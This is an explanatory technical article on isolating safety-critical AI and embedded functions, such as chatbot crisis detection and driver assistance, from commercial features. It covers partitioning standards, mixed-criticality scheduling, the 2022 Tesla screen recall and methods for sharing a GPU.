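# Isolating safety-critical AI functions from commercial features in deployed systems

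## What isolation means and how it fails

Many deployed AI systems combine functions that protect people with functions that earn money or make the product more pleasant to use. The protective functions include braking for a pedestrian, raising an alarm at a patient's bedside and blocking advice on self-harm. Both kinds often share chips, queues, models and data, so problems on the commercial side can spread to the protective side. Isolation is the practice of designing a system to prevent that spread. Much of its vocabulary comes from engineers of embedded systems, the computers inside cars and aircraft, who worked on the problem long before chatbots were common.

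A hypothetical hospital chatbot sells appointments by finding a free slot, taking payment and suggesting a check-up package. It also runs every incoming message through a classifier that looks for signs of crisis, such as talk of suicide, and alerts a nurse when it finds them. Patients use the same text box whether they are rescheduling a scan or are in crisis.

Cerebral, an American online mental health company, ran a patient chat that carried both appointment changes and calls for help. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, found that 0.55% of the 102,471 messages patients sent in October 2022 were crisis messages.

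### The basic terms

A safety-critical function, such as crisis detection in the hospital chatbot, is one whose failure or delay can let people come to serious harm. A commercial feature, such as booking, is one that a company offers for revenue, convenience or engagement, and whose loss harms the business but endangers nobody. Failure includes doing nothing. NASA's *SWE-205*, a requirement for deciding which software is safety-critical, has reviewers look for hazards that software causes by failing to act as well as by acting wrongly. This matters because when a crisis detector breaks, no alert is sent and nobody sees an error.

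Interference occurs when one function's load, fault or change degrades another function. Criticality is the rank engineers give a task or request based on the harm its failure would cause. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes one such ranking, safety integrity levels 1 to 4, in which traffic lights could need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. Criticality does not depend on who pays, so a caller in crisis who has never paid the hospital anything outranks a regular customer who wants a Saturday appointment.

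The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens when the crisis classifier cannot run or misses its deadline. If the system fails open, messages go through unchecked and the chatbot keeps selling appointments. If it fails closed, the system blocks them. Blocking would shut out the people the check is meant to protect, although it is the cautious choice for many filters. The hospital could route unchecked messages to the nurses instead, but an outage during a booking rush would overwhelm them with appointment requests.

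Each of these labels applies to a use of software rather than to the software itself. If the hospital uses one language model for both jobs, a call to the model is commercial when its output picks a booking form and safety-critical when its output determines whether a nurse gets an alert. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a system that sent the transcript of each completed conversation with Sona, a mental health chatbot, to Claude Opus 4.7. Other customers use this general-purpose model to write code or summarise contracts, but in Sona its output could prompt a clinician to phone a person at risk of suicide.

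European lawmakers adopted a similar test in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only convenience or optimisation no longer counts as a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, an AI feature that reduces a factory's energy use is not a safety component if its failure only wastes energy. AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown does count as one.

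### Independence from load and independence from change

Isolation of a safety function may mean independence from load or independence from change. Independence from load means that a surge in bookings does not delay crisis detection. If a hospital opens flu vaccination bookings at nine in the morning and thousands of people write in, a message about suicide at ten past nine should reach a nurse as fast as it would at three in the morning. Independence from change means that a new booking model does not alter crisis detection, so messages that triggered an alert before the update still trigger one after it.

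The two failures need different tests. To test for load, engineers can flood the booking side with artificial requests and time the alerts. The hospital would have to set its own deadline for those alerts, since *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* notes that no industry standard exists for how quickly a service must refer a person to crisis resources after they disclose suicide risk. To test for change, engineers have to run the old and new systems on the same crisis messages and compare the outputs. The failures also last for different lengths of time. A delay caused by a surge usually ends soon after the surge does, while an altered detector keeps missing messages until somebody notices.

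The detector has to check every message, including bookings, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are crises. Even on its own machine, it therefore needs enough capacity for the busiest hour of the commercial service.

### Three routes of interference

**Shared resources** are the processor, memory and power that several functions use. In the hospital, long booking conversations might fill the memory of a chip that also runs the crisis classifier, making the classifier wait or crash. Overheating also slows everything running on a chip. Engineers can give the classifier a partition, meaning a fixed share of processor time, memory or hardware that other functions cannot take. But one partition's timing still depends on what the others on the chip are doing. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) points out that partitions on an integrated chip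 still share caches (small, fast stores of recently used data), the connections between components, and the access points to main memory.

**Shared queues** can cause delays even when the processors are half idle. Suppliers of language models commonly cap how many calls a customer can make per minute. If bookings use up the hospital's allowance, the supplier refuses the next call, which may be a crisis check. Engineers call it priority inversion when a more critical task has to wait for a less critical one to finish.

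The longest delay is often the wait for human staff. Before Cerebral had a crisis detector, its average response time to chat messages was over nine hours, according to an internal analysis. The company then added a filter of 275 words and phrases, followed by a simple statistical classifier, and posted suspected crises to a separate channel for crisis specialists. The daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's review fell to between 8 and 13 minutes. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against medians and has no control group, but the gap is far too wide for those flaws to explain. Swaminathan and colleagues also found that specialists took a median of no more than a minute once a message appeared in their channel. Nearly all of the remaining delay came earlier, in a system whose detection script ran only once every ten minutes.

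Prioritizing urgent messages can delay replies to others. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* reports that in an online peer-support forum, the median wait for a moderator's reply to a crisis message fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 47 minutes when software began to sort messages by urgency, and to 29 minutes after the moderators were trained. For the least urgent messages, the median wait fell from 38 minutes to 22 with the software, then rose to 33 after the training. The added delay was small, and these messages were still answered sooner than before the software was introduced. The delay might have been longer in a forum with busier moderators.

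Sona's clinicians also had a queue of this kind. One channel carried 234 alerts from a questionnaire and 50 from the model's reading of conversations. For the alerts whose timing the study could calculate, clinicians first tried to reach the person after 11.5 minutes on average, but they reached only 73 of the 172 people concerned. Clinicians were on duty around the clock five days a week, and the questionnaire went out only in those hours. People also used the chatbot at weekends, when 3 of the questionnaire alerts and 8 of the conversation alerts arrived, and reserving processor time would not have helped with those 8.

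**Shared models, data or configuration** can let a change to a commercial feature affect a safety function. Suppose a cleaning step shortens each message before any model sees it, and the booking team cuts the limit to 150 characters to save money. Appointment requests are short, so bookings work as before. But at Cerebral, messages containing a crisis-related term had a median length of 170 characters, against 83 for the rest. A 150-character limit would have cut the end off more than half of these messages. The booking team might not know that the crisis classifier uses the same cleaned text. This is hidden coupling, a dependency that no interface or design document shows.

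### Why operators share anyway

Separation costs money, and much of the processor capacity bought for it sits idle. To guarantee that a critical function always finishes in time, engineers reserve enough processor time for its worst case. *Efficient Schedulability Test for Dynamic-Priority Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems* (2020) observes that critical functions rarely run that long, so such systems are severely under-used in practice. In a mixed-criticality system, functions of different criticality share one platform. The usual remedy is to lend the spare time to less critical tasks and take it back when a critical task overruns its ordinary estimate. In many designs, the system then drops all the less critical tasks at once. *Resource Efficient Isolation Mechanisms in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2020) calls this unreasonable when only some critical tasks need more time.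 In the hospital's case, the booking page would stop working whenever one crisis check ran long.

The other reason is a shortage of data, because crises are rare and labelling them is slow. Cerebral trained its first classifier on 721 messages. A developer with so few examples has good cause to start from a model already trained on a lot of other text, and the National Academies describe how a single pre-trained model can serve as the base for many task-specific systems. The hospital's booking messages could also teach a detector how patients ordinarily write, but a strict separation of data would prevent this.

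*Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* summarises a practice that requires engineers to treat all the safety functions on a shared platform as if they belonged to the highest integrity level, unless they can guarantee that the functions are independent. Proving isolation therefore reduces testing, and the savings can offset some of the cost of the hardware that isolation leaves idle.

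Between full separation and full sharing lie several intermediate designs. For the hospital chatbot they would compare roughly as follows.

| Design | What it saves | Can a booking surge delay detection? | Can a booking change alter detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware, models and data | Nothing | Only through message volume and shared staff | Only by changing what callers write |
| One machine with partitions, separate models | A second machine | Slightly, through caches and memory | Only through shared data or settings |
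| One pool of servers with a ranked queue, separate models | Most of the idle reserve as well | Yes, if the ranking is wrong or a long booking job cannot stop midway | Only through shared data or settings |
| One pre-trained base with a separate final classifier for each job | Computation and training data | Yes | Yes, whenever the base changes |
| One model for both jobs | The upkeep of a second model | Yes | Yes, with any retraining |

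The range is less orderly than the table suggests, because two functions can share load without sharing changes, or the reverse. Two copies of one model on separate servers don't share load, but an update to that model reaches both. Two different models on one crowded chip can be updated separately, but heavy use of one can slow the other. A hospital that wants to keep a shared model can freeze the crisis copy at a tested version while it continues to update the booking copy, though it must then maintain an ageing model.

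### What machine learning adds

In ordinary software, engineers use modules to contain the effects of changes. A programmer can rewrite the inside of a module, and the rest of the program should work as before as long as the module's outputs still meet its written specification. Learned components weaken both the specification and the containment that depends on it. According to the National Academies, a learned component is specified by a set of training examples instead of a written description of what it should do. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

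The inside of a learned component does not divide neatly either. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google named this problem CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). If the distribution of one input signal shifts and the model is retrained, the weights on all the other signals may change. Adding or removing a signal, or selecting the training data differently, can have the same effect. If the hospital uses one model for both jobs and retrains it on a million new booking messages, the training can change any part of the model.

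This problem is worse for crisis detection because crises are rare. Training usually minimises the average error, and the National Academies warn that statistical learning tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. At Cerebral's crisis rate of 0.55%, a classifier that marked every message as harmless would be right 99.45% of the time. A retrained model can therefore score better overall while catching fewer crises. Developers can counter this by weighting a missed crisis far more heavily than a false alarm, and Cerebral's developers used a ratio of 20 to 1. Every later retraining has to keep that weighting, including any that the booking team orders.

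Two models are not isolated if one relies on the other's output. Suppose the booking model gives each message an urgency score that runs too high, and the crisis detector has learned to raise an alert only above 0.8. The booking team corrects the score. The booking product improves, the data format stays the same, and every software test passes, but urgent messages now score 0.6 and no longer trigger an alert. Sculley and colleagues describe how a model fits itself to a faulty signal and then breaks when someone corrects the signal without notice. They recommend access controls, so that no team can use another's output unannounced, and frozen copies of signals that engineers replace only after testing. Their paper draws on experience at one company and reports no measurements, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

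Testing after each change offers limited protection because crisis examples are scarce. Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's detector on a benchmark of conversations annotated by four clinical experts. It caught all 58 that showed active suicidal thoughts, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate extends down to 93.8%, so the true miss rate could be about 6 in 100. If an update to the underlying model made the detector miss 3 in 100, it could still catch all 58 when the test was repeated.

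## One vehicle computer for driver assistance and entertainment

Carmakers used to give each electronic function its own small computer. Many now run driver assistance, the instrument display and entertainment on one chip with several processor cores. Lucas, Chappuis and colleagues, in *VOSYSmonitor, a TrustZone-based Hypervisor for ISO 26262 Mixed-critical System*, link this trend to the spread of multicore chips. One computer needs one housing, one cooling system and less cabling. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, add that separate platforms duplicate hardware, which makes them a poor fit for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power. The functions also need each other's data. For example, the instrument display has to show whether driver assistance is active.

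Driver assistance, the instrument display and entertainment have very different needs. Driver assistance has to meet its deadline every time, because a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in half a second, and one late response can injure a pedestrian even if the average response is fast. The instrument display needs far less computation, but it has to show the correct speed, selected gear and warning lights. Entertainment needs a large operating system such as Android or Linux, an internet connection, other companies' apps and frequent updates, but a half-second delay in starting a song is harmless. eeNews Automotive's *Architectures for ISO 26262 systems with multiple ASIL requirements* describes consumer applications as impossible to prove safe, yet they may have to share a processor with a safety function such as blind-spot detection.

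The ASIL in that title stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level, the car industry's ranking of criticality. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and come from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Software with no safety requirement, including most entertainment software, is labeled QM, for "quality management".

### Partitioning in aircraft

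Aircraft engineers faced the same move to shared computers earlier. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, describes airliners in which the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system each had its own computer. A fault in one rarely reached another because they shared so little. But a large airliner could carry as many as 50 processors for its main functions, and one faulty processor could ground the plane.

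Separation also created a safety problem. The autothrottle controlled engine thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, but a change in either affects the other, so each system kept disrupting the other's corrections. Rushby attributes some of the confusing cockpit modes behind fatal crashes to this split. A shared computer could coordinate the two, provided that it stopped faults from spreading as well as separate computers had. As an example of a fault that spread, Rushby cites the Phobos 1 spacecraft, which was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

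Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for partitioning: a shared system should be as good at containing faults as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and dedicated communication lines. A second version requires that software in one partition has no effect on the behaviour or performance of software in another. Engineers can then test and certify a function while the other partitions are empty and expect it to run identically once they are full. This version needs some refinement because most functions exchange data.

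Rushby divides the task into spatial and temporal partitioning. Spatial partitioning stops software in one partition from changing another partition's software or private data, or commanding its devices. Temporal partitioning stops it from affecting the service another partition gets from shared resources, including how fast and how regularly it gets that service.

ARINC 653, an aviation standard, defines a common interface between the operating system and its applications based on these ideas. Before the flight, engineers give each partition a fixed area of memory and fixed windows in a repeating timetable. When a window closes, the operating system switches to the next partition whether or not the current one has finished. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for such software, cites a warning that compliance with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. The manufacturer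 still has to produce evidence that the partitions on a particular computer behave as the standard specifies.

### Freedom from interference in cars

The equivalent idea in ISO 26262 is "freedom from interference". TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) explains that one element is free from interference from another if no failure of the second can cause the first to fail. AUTOSAR (2023), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes a common software architecture, notes that unless higher-rated components are protected in this way from lower-rated ones, all the software on the computer has to meet the highest ASIL present. Carmakers won't develop a music app to ASIL D, so they have to isolate it from driver-assistance software if both run on one chip.

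This rule is narrower than Rushby's standard because it protects only the higher-rated component. It allows a failure in driver assistance to stop the music, and it allows two components with the same rating to interfere with each other. Rushby advised partitioning even between functions of equal criticality, because certification is better at showing that a function does its job than at showing that it has no unintended effects on other functions.

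The standard sorts interference into three classes of fault. The right-hand column below applies them to a merged vehicle computer.

| Class | Typical faults | What might happen in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | Blocked execution, deadlock, wrongly allocated processor time | A map animation holds the processor and pedestrian detection starts late |
| Memory | Corrupted contents, access to another component's memory, stack overflow | A media player writes past the end of its buffer into the list of detected obstacles |
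| Exchange of information | Lost, delayed, repeated, corrupted or misaddressed messages | The display keeps showing an old speed because new readings have stopped arriving |

### How the computer enforces the separation

The hypervisor, a thin layer of software that lets several operating systems run on one chip, provides the broadest part of the isolation. ELISA's *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System* describes the privilege levels of Arm processors, where applications have the least privilege, the operating system has more, and the hypervisor typically has more still. A fault in the entertainment system's copy of Linux should therefore not change the hypervisor's settings.

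Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor, gives each partition its own fixed set of cores, memory and peripherals. On an eight-core chip, an integrator might give four cores to driver assistance, two to the instruments and two to entertainment. A demanding game could then use both entertainment cores but no others. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) says this approach may reduce overall performance but is still desirable for safety-critical work.

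The cores still compete for caches and main memory. Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor, CLARE, that reduces this competition by reserving part of the cache for each partition, so that one cannot push out the other's data, and by reserving a share of the memory traffic for each. Unexpectedly, they ran the neural networks in the untrusted partition, alongside Linux, and put a monitor and a simple controller in the safe one. When the machine's state approached a dangerous limit, the monitor switched control to the simple controller. They demonstrated this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, not on a car in traffic, but the design suggests that some parts of "driver assistance" may belong in different partitions.

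Within a partition, or on a smaller processor without a hypervisor, a circuit called a memory-protection unit can separate applications by checking memory accesses against a list of permitted regions. The process AUTOSAR describes is roughly as follows.

1. The operating system, running in a privileged mode, loads the list of regions that the next application may read, write or execute.
2. The application runs in an ordinary mode in which it cannot change the list.
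3. If it tries to write to a forbidden region, the hardware blocks the write and interrupts the program.
4. The operating system shuts down or restarts the whole partition that contains the faulty application.

The restrictions do not apply to software running in privileged mode. A memory-protection unit built into one core also cannot stop accesses by other cores or by direct-memory-access controllers, which copy data without involving the processor. The operating system restarts a partition as a whole, so restarting a faulty component also interrupts the healthy ones in the same partition.

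Memory protection does not stop a program from getting stuck in a loop inside its own memory. Engineers handle this with a watchdog, a timer that resets the computer unless the software keeps signalling that it is working. In AUTOSAR's version, programs report when they reach set checkpoints. One check counts whether a repeating task reports too often or too rarely, and another measures the time between two checkpoints. The time check makes its comparison only when the program reaches the second checkpoint, so engineers need the counting check or another safeguard to detect a program that never gets there.

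How a watchdog responds to a fault matters as much as whether it detects one. It can trigger anything from error handling in one component to a reset of the entire chip, and resetting the chip to fix a frozen music player would also interrupt driver assistance.

A missed deadline is also poor evidence of which task caused the delay. If a display task runs too long, the driver-monitoring task behind it finishes late, and a simple deadline check wrongly identifies driver monitoring as the cause. Instead of checking deadlines, AUTOSAR's operating system therefore limits how long each task may run, how long it may lock a shared resource and how soon it may start again.

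The sender adds a counter and a checksum to each message. The receiver recalculates the checksum to detect corruption and checks the counter to detect lost or repeated messages. A counter that stops rising indicates that the speed reading is old. The checksum also covers an identification number known only to the sender and receiver, which helps to detect misdirected messages. In one of AUTOSAR's formats, the checksum has only 8 bits, so two identification numbers can produce the same checksum and a misdirected message can go undetected. Checksums also cannot detect a speed that the sender calculated incorrectly.

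All these defences may still depend on one power supply and one clock. A safety island is a small separate processor, often on the same chip, that avoids this dependence. In Texas Instruments' Jacinto chips, the island has its own voltage, clock, reset and peripherals, so it can keep running critical functions when the main part of the chip crashes or needs a restart. Firewalls on the internal connections block less critical components from reaching the island's memory. Arm's *Implement safety-critical isolation using safety island architecture* describes how an island monitors the main processor and, if that processor fails, takes over functions such as slowing and stopping the car. A small, simple processor can handle these functions because they are much less demanding than driving.

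### When a critical task runs long

In 2007 Steve Vestal proposed a model for letting other tasks use the processor time that critical tasks reserve but rarely need. It assumes that a task's "worst-case" running time depends on how certain engineers need to be. Measurements may suggest that a task never takes more than 8 ms, while a cautious analysis can rule out only times above 13 ms.

*Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans with the optimistic figures until a task exceeds its optimistic figure. The system then switches to a high-criticality mode, in which it plans with the cautious figures and may suspend the less critical tasks.

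Suppose one processor core runs two tasks. Display task L draws map animations and needs 2 ms of processor time every 5 ms. Driver-monitoring task H checks whether the driver is watching the road and has to finish within 20 ms. H has a normal budget of 8 ms and a worst case of 13 ms. L runs first whenever it is ready because its deadlines are closer together.

In an ordinary cycle, L and H each take 8 of the 20 ms, leaving 4 ms spare, and H finishes at 14 ms. In a bad cycle, H takes its full 13 ms. The table shows that cycle, with H's accumulated running time.

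| Interval | If L keeps running | If the scheduler drops L at 14 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 ms | L | L |
| 2–5 ms | H (3 ms so far) | H (3 ms so far) |
| 5–7 ms | L | L |
| 7–10 ms | H (6 ms) | H (6 ms) |
| 10–12 ms | L | L |
| 12–14 ms | H (8 ms) | H (8 ms), budget used up |
| 14–15 ms | H (9 ms) | H (9 ms) |
| 15–17 ms | L | H (11 ms) |
| 17–19 ms | H (11 ms) | H (13 ms), finished |
| 19–20 ms | H (12 ms), deadline missed | Free |

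At 14 ms, H has used its normal budget without finishing, so the scheduler drops L. H then finishes at 19 ms, 1 ms before its deadline. If L had kept running, H would have had only 12 of the 13 ms it needed.

Giving H priority because it is more critical would make L miss its deadline at 5 ms every time, since H would occupy the first 8 ms even on a good cycle. A fixed timetable could not guarantee both tasks either, because L's 8 ms and H's 13 ms add up to 21 ms in a 20 ms cycle. The carmaker would have to buy a faster chip and leave much of it idle on almost every cycle.

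The scheme depends heavily on the 13 ms figure. If H ever needed 15 ms, it would finish at 21 ms and miss the deadline even with L gone. Such a figure is hard to establish for a neural network. Nesti and colleagues point out that deep-learning software and its hardware accelerators are designed to perform well on average rather than in the worst case, and that delays become more variable when several networks share an accelerator.

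The objection that dropping less critical tasks is too crude applies to L as well, since the same display might carry a warning that the driver needs when driver monitoring has a problem. Dropping L also violates Rushby's standard, because an overrun in H now stops L, although ISO 26262 allows a higher-rated task to stop a lower-rated one. A supplier that has tested the display carefully has some reason to complain if an overrun in someone else's task can switch it off.

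This matters more the longer L stays off. In the example, L misses only the run due at 15 ms and can return at 20 ms. A driver would hardly notice one missing animation frame. The objection is much stronger against a system that suspends the display until a restart.

The scheduler could also shorten L instead of dropping it. If L started at 15 ms and drew a simplified frame in 1 ms, H would resume at 16 ms and finish at exactly 20 ms. This works only if the processor takes no time to switch between tasks, so a real design would need a frame that takes less than 1 ms to draw, or a slightly faster chip.

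Sprave and colleagues built a version that keeps some less critical tasks running in an emergency. Their chip has an array of small processors, and the simplest arrangement uses three. One always runs critical tasks, another always runs less critical ones, and the third normally runs less critical tasks but switches to critical ones when needed.

These processors cannot interrupt a task once it has started, so the system has to decide early. To find the latest time it can decide, it subtracts the critical task's worst-case running time and the time the switch may take from the task's deadline. If H had to wait behind another critical task, its latest start would be 20 − 13 = 7 ms. A 2 ms run of L could have just begun on the shared processor, so the system would have to decide slightly before 5 ms. In a case study with an autonomous-driving workload, the design cut idle time by 65.5% and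 doubled the throughput of less critical tasks, compared with dedicated hardware for each kind of task, while adding less than 0.8% to the running time. This suggests that H can be protected without switching off everything else, but one case study can't establish how the design would perform with a whole car's software.

The remaining option is to classify tasks more finely. If the display task draws both the map and the brake warning, engineers can move the warning into a task with a higher rating, so that only the map can be suspended. This takes design effort rather than processor time, and it seems the obvious step before debating schedulers.

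### The Tesla recall of May 2022

In May 2022 Tesla recalled 129,960 cars because the processor behind the central screen could overheat, according to its filing with the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-296*, 2022). The recall covered certain Model S and Model X cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and certain Model 3 and Model Y cars from model year 2022. Tesla estimated that 1% of them, about 1,300 cars, had the defect.

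During fast charging, or while the car prepared for it, the infotainment processor might not cool enough. It could then slow down or restart, leaving the central screen lagging or blank. Besides maps and music, the driver could lose the rear-view camera image, the settings that keep the windscreen clear, the indicator for drive, neutral or reverse, and the warning lights. Tesla acknowledged that this might increase the risk of a collision. The only warning would be the faulty screen. A lagging camera image may be more dangerous than a blank one, because a driver can reverse by it without realising it is out of date.

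Memory protection and time budgets offer little defence against heat, because a hypervisor's partitions on one chip all share the chip's temperature. If overheating halved the speed of the processor in the scheduling example, H's normal running time would rise from 8 ms to 16 ms and its worst case to 26 ms, so H could miss the 20 ms deadline even with the processor to itself. Part 9 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) includes requirements for analysing dependent failures, which include cases where a single cause disables several functions.

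On the day of the filing, Tesla began sending cars a firmware update that managed the processor's temperature better. The update was quick and free for owners, and it addressed the overheating. But a software update could not give the camera image and the warning lights their own processor, so another fault that slowed or restarted the shared one could affect them again.

### What a certified platform leaves open

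Chip makers now sell processors intended to run driver assistance and entertainment together, including Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride Flex and Nvidia's DRIVE Thor. Arm says safety islands can meet requirements from ASIL B to ASIL D. Such claims apply to the hardware on which a carmaker builds its system.

Software platforms are moving in the same direction. Eclipse S-CORE's *AI Platform*, a draft proposal for an open-source vehicle platform, aims to support AI functions up to ASIL B on QNX, an operating system common in safety-related products. Linux would mainly serve other functions, including language models for conversation with the driver. Under the proposal, the software that runs neural networks for safety-related perception must be certified. Data these networks exchange through the graphics processor must arrive within a bounded time and stay isolated from everything else, which is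 difficult because graphics processors are hard to partition.

Much of this is still a plan. The developers have yet to choose the software that will run neural networks on QNX, and they have left the detailed safety analysis for later. They also warn that the platform's recording tools may miss data passing between graphics tasks, so engineers investigating a fault might lack the evidence they need.

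More mature platforms have limits too. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) states that systems built with AUTOSAR's safety mechanisms can still be unsafe. AUTOSAR assigns no ASIL ratings to the parts of its architecture, because the right rating depends on the hardware, the car and the development process. A computer with a separate partition for entertainment still needs freedom from interference, but providing it is outside the scope of the newer of AUTOSAR's two platforms, which is designed for high-performance computers. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* reports timing problems in live projects that the existing safety mechanisms do not solve.

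AUTOSAR says its architecture is at best a "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier develops without knowing the particular car, using assumptions about how others will use it. The carmaker has to check that those assumptions hold. For example, a supplier might certify an operating system on the assumption that no task will lock a shared resource for more than 1 ms. A display driver that locks one for 3 ms would undermine the guarantee, even though nobody has changed the certified code.

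Even a perfect platform would ensure only that an application can run without interference. A certified operating system might guarantee driver monitoring 13 ms of processor time in every 20 ms, but the neural network could still fail to recognise a sleeping driver who is wearing sunglasses.

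## One GPU for a critical neural network and other work

A hypervisor can reserve processor cores for driver assistance, but the neural networks that recognise pedestrians usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), which the entertainment system may also need. A second GPU would solve this but add power use, heat and cost. Several programs can instead share one GPU, using methods that differ greatly in how long a critical program may have to wait.

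A program sends work to a GPU as kernels, which are small computations such as the matrix multiplication in a single layer of a network. *Berth* (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the image-recognition network ResNet-50 launched 222 kernels for each request. The GPU splits each kernel into blocks and places them on its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the arithmetic. A small chip for robots may have 8 SMs, and a data-centre GPU more than 100.

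Programs queue their kernels in streams. Kernels in one stream run in order, while kernels in different streams can run together if the GPU has room. Each program normally has its own context, which holds its memory addresses and waiting work, but all contexts share the same main memory and the paths to it.

### How a critical network ends up waiting

Suppose one program runs both a voice assistant and pedestrian detection. The assistant launches a 60 ms kernel that fills every SM, and 1 ms later the detector launches its first kernel. NVIDIA's *Green Contexts* describes this situation, in which the urgent kernel can start only when blocks of the earlier one finish. Here that could take 59 ms, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 1.6 metres. Even if some SMs are free, the second kernel may have to wait until the first has finished completely if the GPU driver puts both in the same hardware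 work queue.

Buttazzo (2024), in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems*, traces the problem to AI frameworks and accelerators, which engineers developed for uses where timing was not an issue. When several networks share a platform, each one normally runs to the end without interruption, so a critical task that becomes ready just after a less critical one has started must wait for it to finish, a problem called priority inversion. *PAAM* (2024) describes a worse case in robots. Many accelerator drivers serve requests in order of arrival, so the most important chain of tasks can wait behind requests from every other chain.

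Buttazzo's commentary introduces a method that breaks a network into stages of several layers each. The scheduler can switch to a more urgent task between stages, and some stages also produce a rough answer in case time runs out. If a network that takes 60 ms to run is split into six equal stages, the longest an urgent task must wait for it falls from 60 ms to 10 ms. The method also uses laser range data to find objects in the camera image and processes the nearest ones first. Distance is an imperfect measure of danger, since a parked van 10 metres away may matter less than a motorcycle approaching from 40 metres. The larger difficulty for a carmaker is that someone must also split the less critical network, which its supplier may deliver as a finished product.

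### Taking turns

By default, an NVIDIA GPU gives separate programs turns of about 2 ms, a method called time slicing. Unlike the frameworks Buttazzo describes, this mechanism can interrupt a kernel partway through. Khodabandehlou and colleagues kept an A100, a data-centre GPU, busy with 61 ms kernels and launched a tiny kernel from another program at random moments. The tiny kernel finished after a median of 0.27 ms, compared with 0.05 ms on an idle GPU, and never took longer than 2.26 ms. The interruptions reduced the throughput of the program running the long kernels by only 1.2%.

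These figures depend on the length of the time slice, which is set for the whole GPU. With the "long" time slice, the same tiny kernel took up to 43 ms. An operator who lengthens the slice to speed up background work could therefore make an urgent program miss its deadlines without changing that program.

A real network also does much worse under time-slicing than one tiny kernel. ResNet-50 kept the GPU busy for only 68% of the 5.3 ms it needed per request, because of short gaps between its kernels. The time-slicer fills such a gap with another program's work, and the network may then wait a full slice to get the GPU back. When ResNet-50 shared the GPU with a program training a language model, 64.9% of its requests met a 15 ms deadline, compared with 97.3% when it ran alone.

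Under time slicing, programs take turns on the GPU but share its caches, so each turn tends to begin with another program's data in them. The GPU as a whole is seldom idle, but a small kernel leaves most of its SMs empty, and no other program can use them during that turn.

### Running side by side

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) fills those empty SMs by letting kernels from several programs run at once. This recovers a lot of capacity, but MPS does not interrupt a running block to make room for an urgent one. In the same ResNet-50 test, no request met its deadline under MPS, even when the training program had a lower priority. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes MPS priority levels as performance hints that do not guarantee the order of execution.

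An operator can cap the share of the GPU that each program may use, but limiting training to 70% does not reserve the other 30% for pedestrian detection. Since version 13.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, MPS has also offered fixed partitions, which reserve SMs for a program and leave them idle when it has no work to run. All the programs still share memory bandwidth.

Crashes are at least as serious a safety problem as the delays. MPS keeps the programs' memory addresses separate, but a fatal GPU fault in one program affects every program sharing that GPU. MPS then accepts no new work until all the affected programs have exited. Such a crash in the voice assistant would therefore also stop pedestrian detection, which is the kind of failure that freedom from interference is supposed to rule out.

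Green Contexts divide SMs inside a single program. A developer could give the assistant 80% of them and the detector 20%, so the detector's first kernel would have free SMs however long the assistant's kernel ran. AMD has a similar feature, and its *Execution contexts* notes that neither kernel can use the whole GPU, so each may run slightly longer. *Question about interoperability of CUDA Graphs Green Context across multiple processes*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that separate programs still take turns unless MPS is also running.

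NVIDIA warns that even green contexts with separate SMs and work queues may not run at the same time. In *Green-context SM provisioning vs the primary context*, a forum user reports giving 8 of a GPU's 36 SMs to an urgent task, but ordinary work from the same program still ran on them. The urgent task's 95th-percentile latency (the time within which 95% of runs finish) rose from 0.59 ms to 2.97 ms. Giving the ordinary work its own green context fixed the problem. Another user, in *Green Context SM Partitioning on RTX PRO 4000 Blackwell*, found that the larger partition took memory bandwidth from the smaller one. These are single reports on particular cards, but a team could repeat the measurements on its own hardware in an afternoon.

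### Splitting the chip into smaller GPUs

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) provides the strongest separation. It splits a supported GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own SMs and its own part of the memory system. The instances still share a chip, a power supply and a cooling system. MIG also doesn't prevent interference within an instance, so if the assistant and the detector belong to one program, they can still interfere with each other unless the developer adds Green Contexts.

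A MIG instance stays reserved for its owner even when idle. In one of Khodabandehlou and colleagues' tests with three critical programs, MIG left the GPU idle 31% of the time while the training job never ran. Operators also can't easily resize instances as demand changes.

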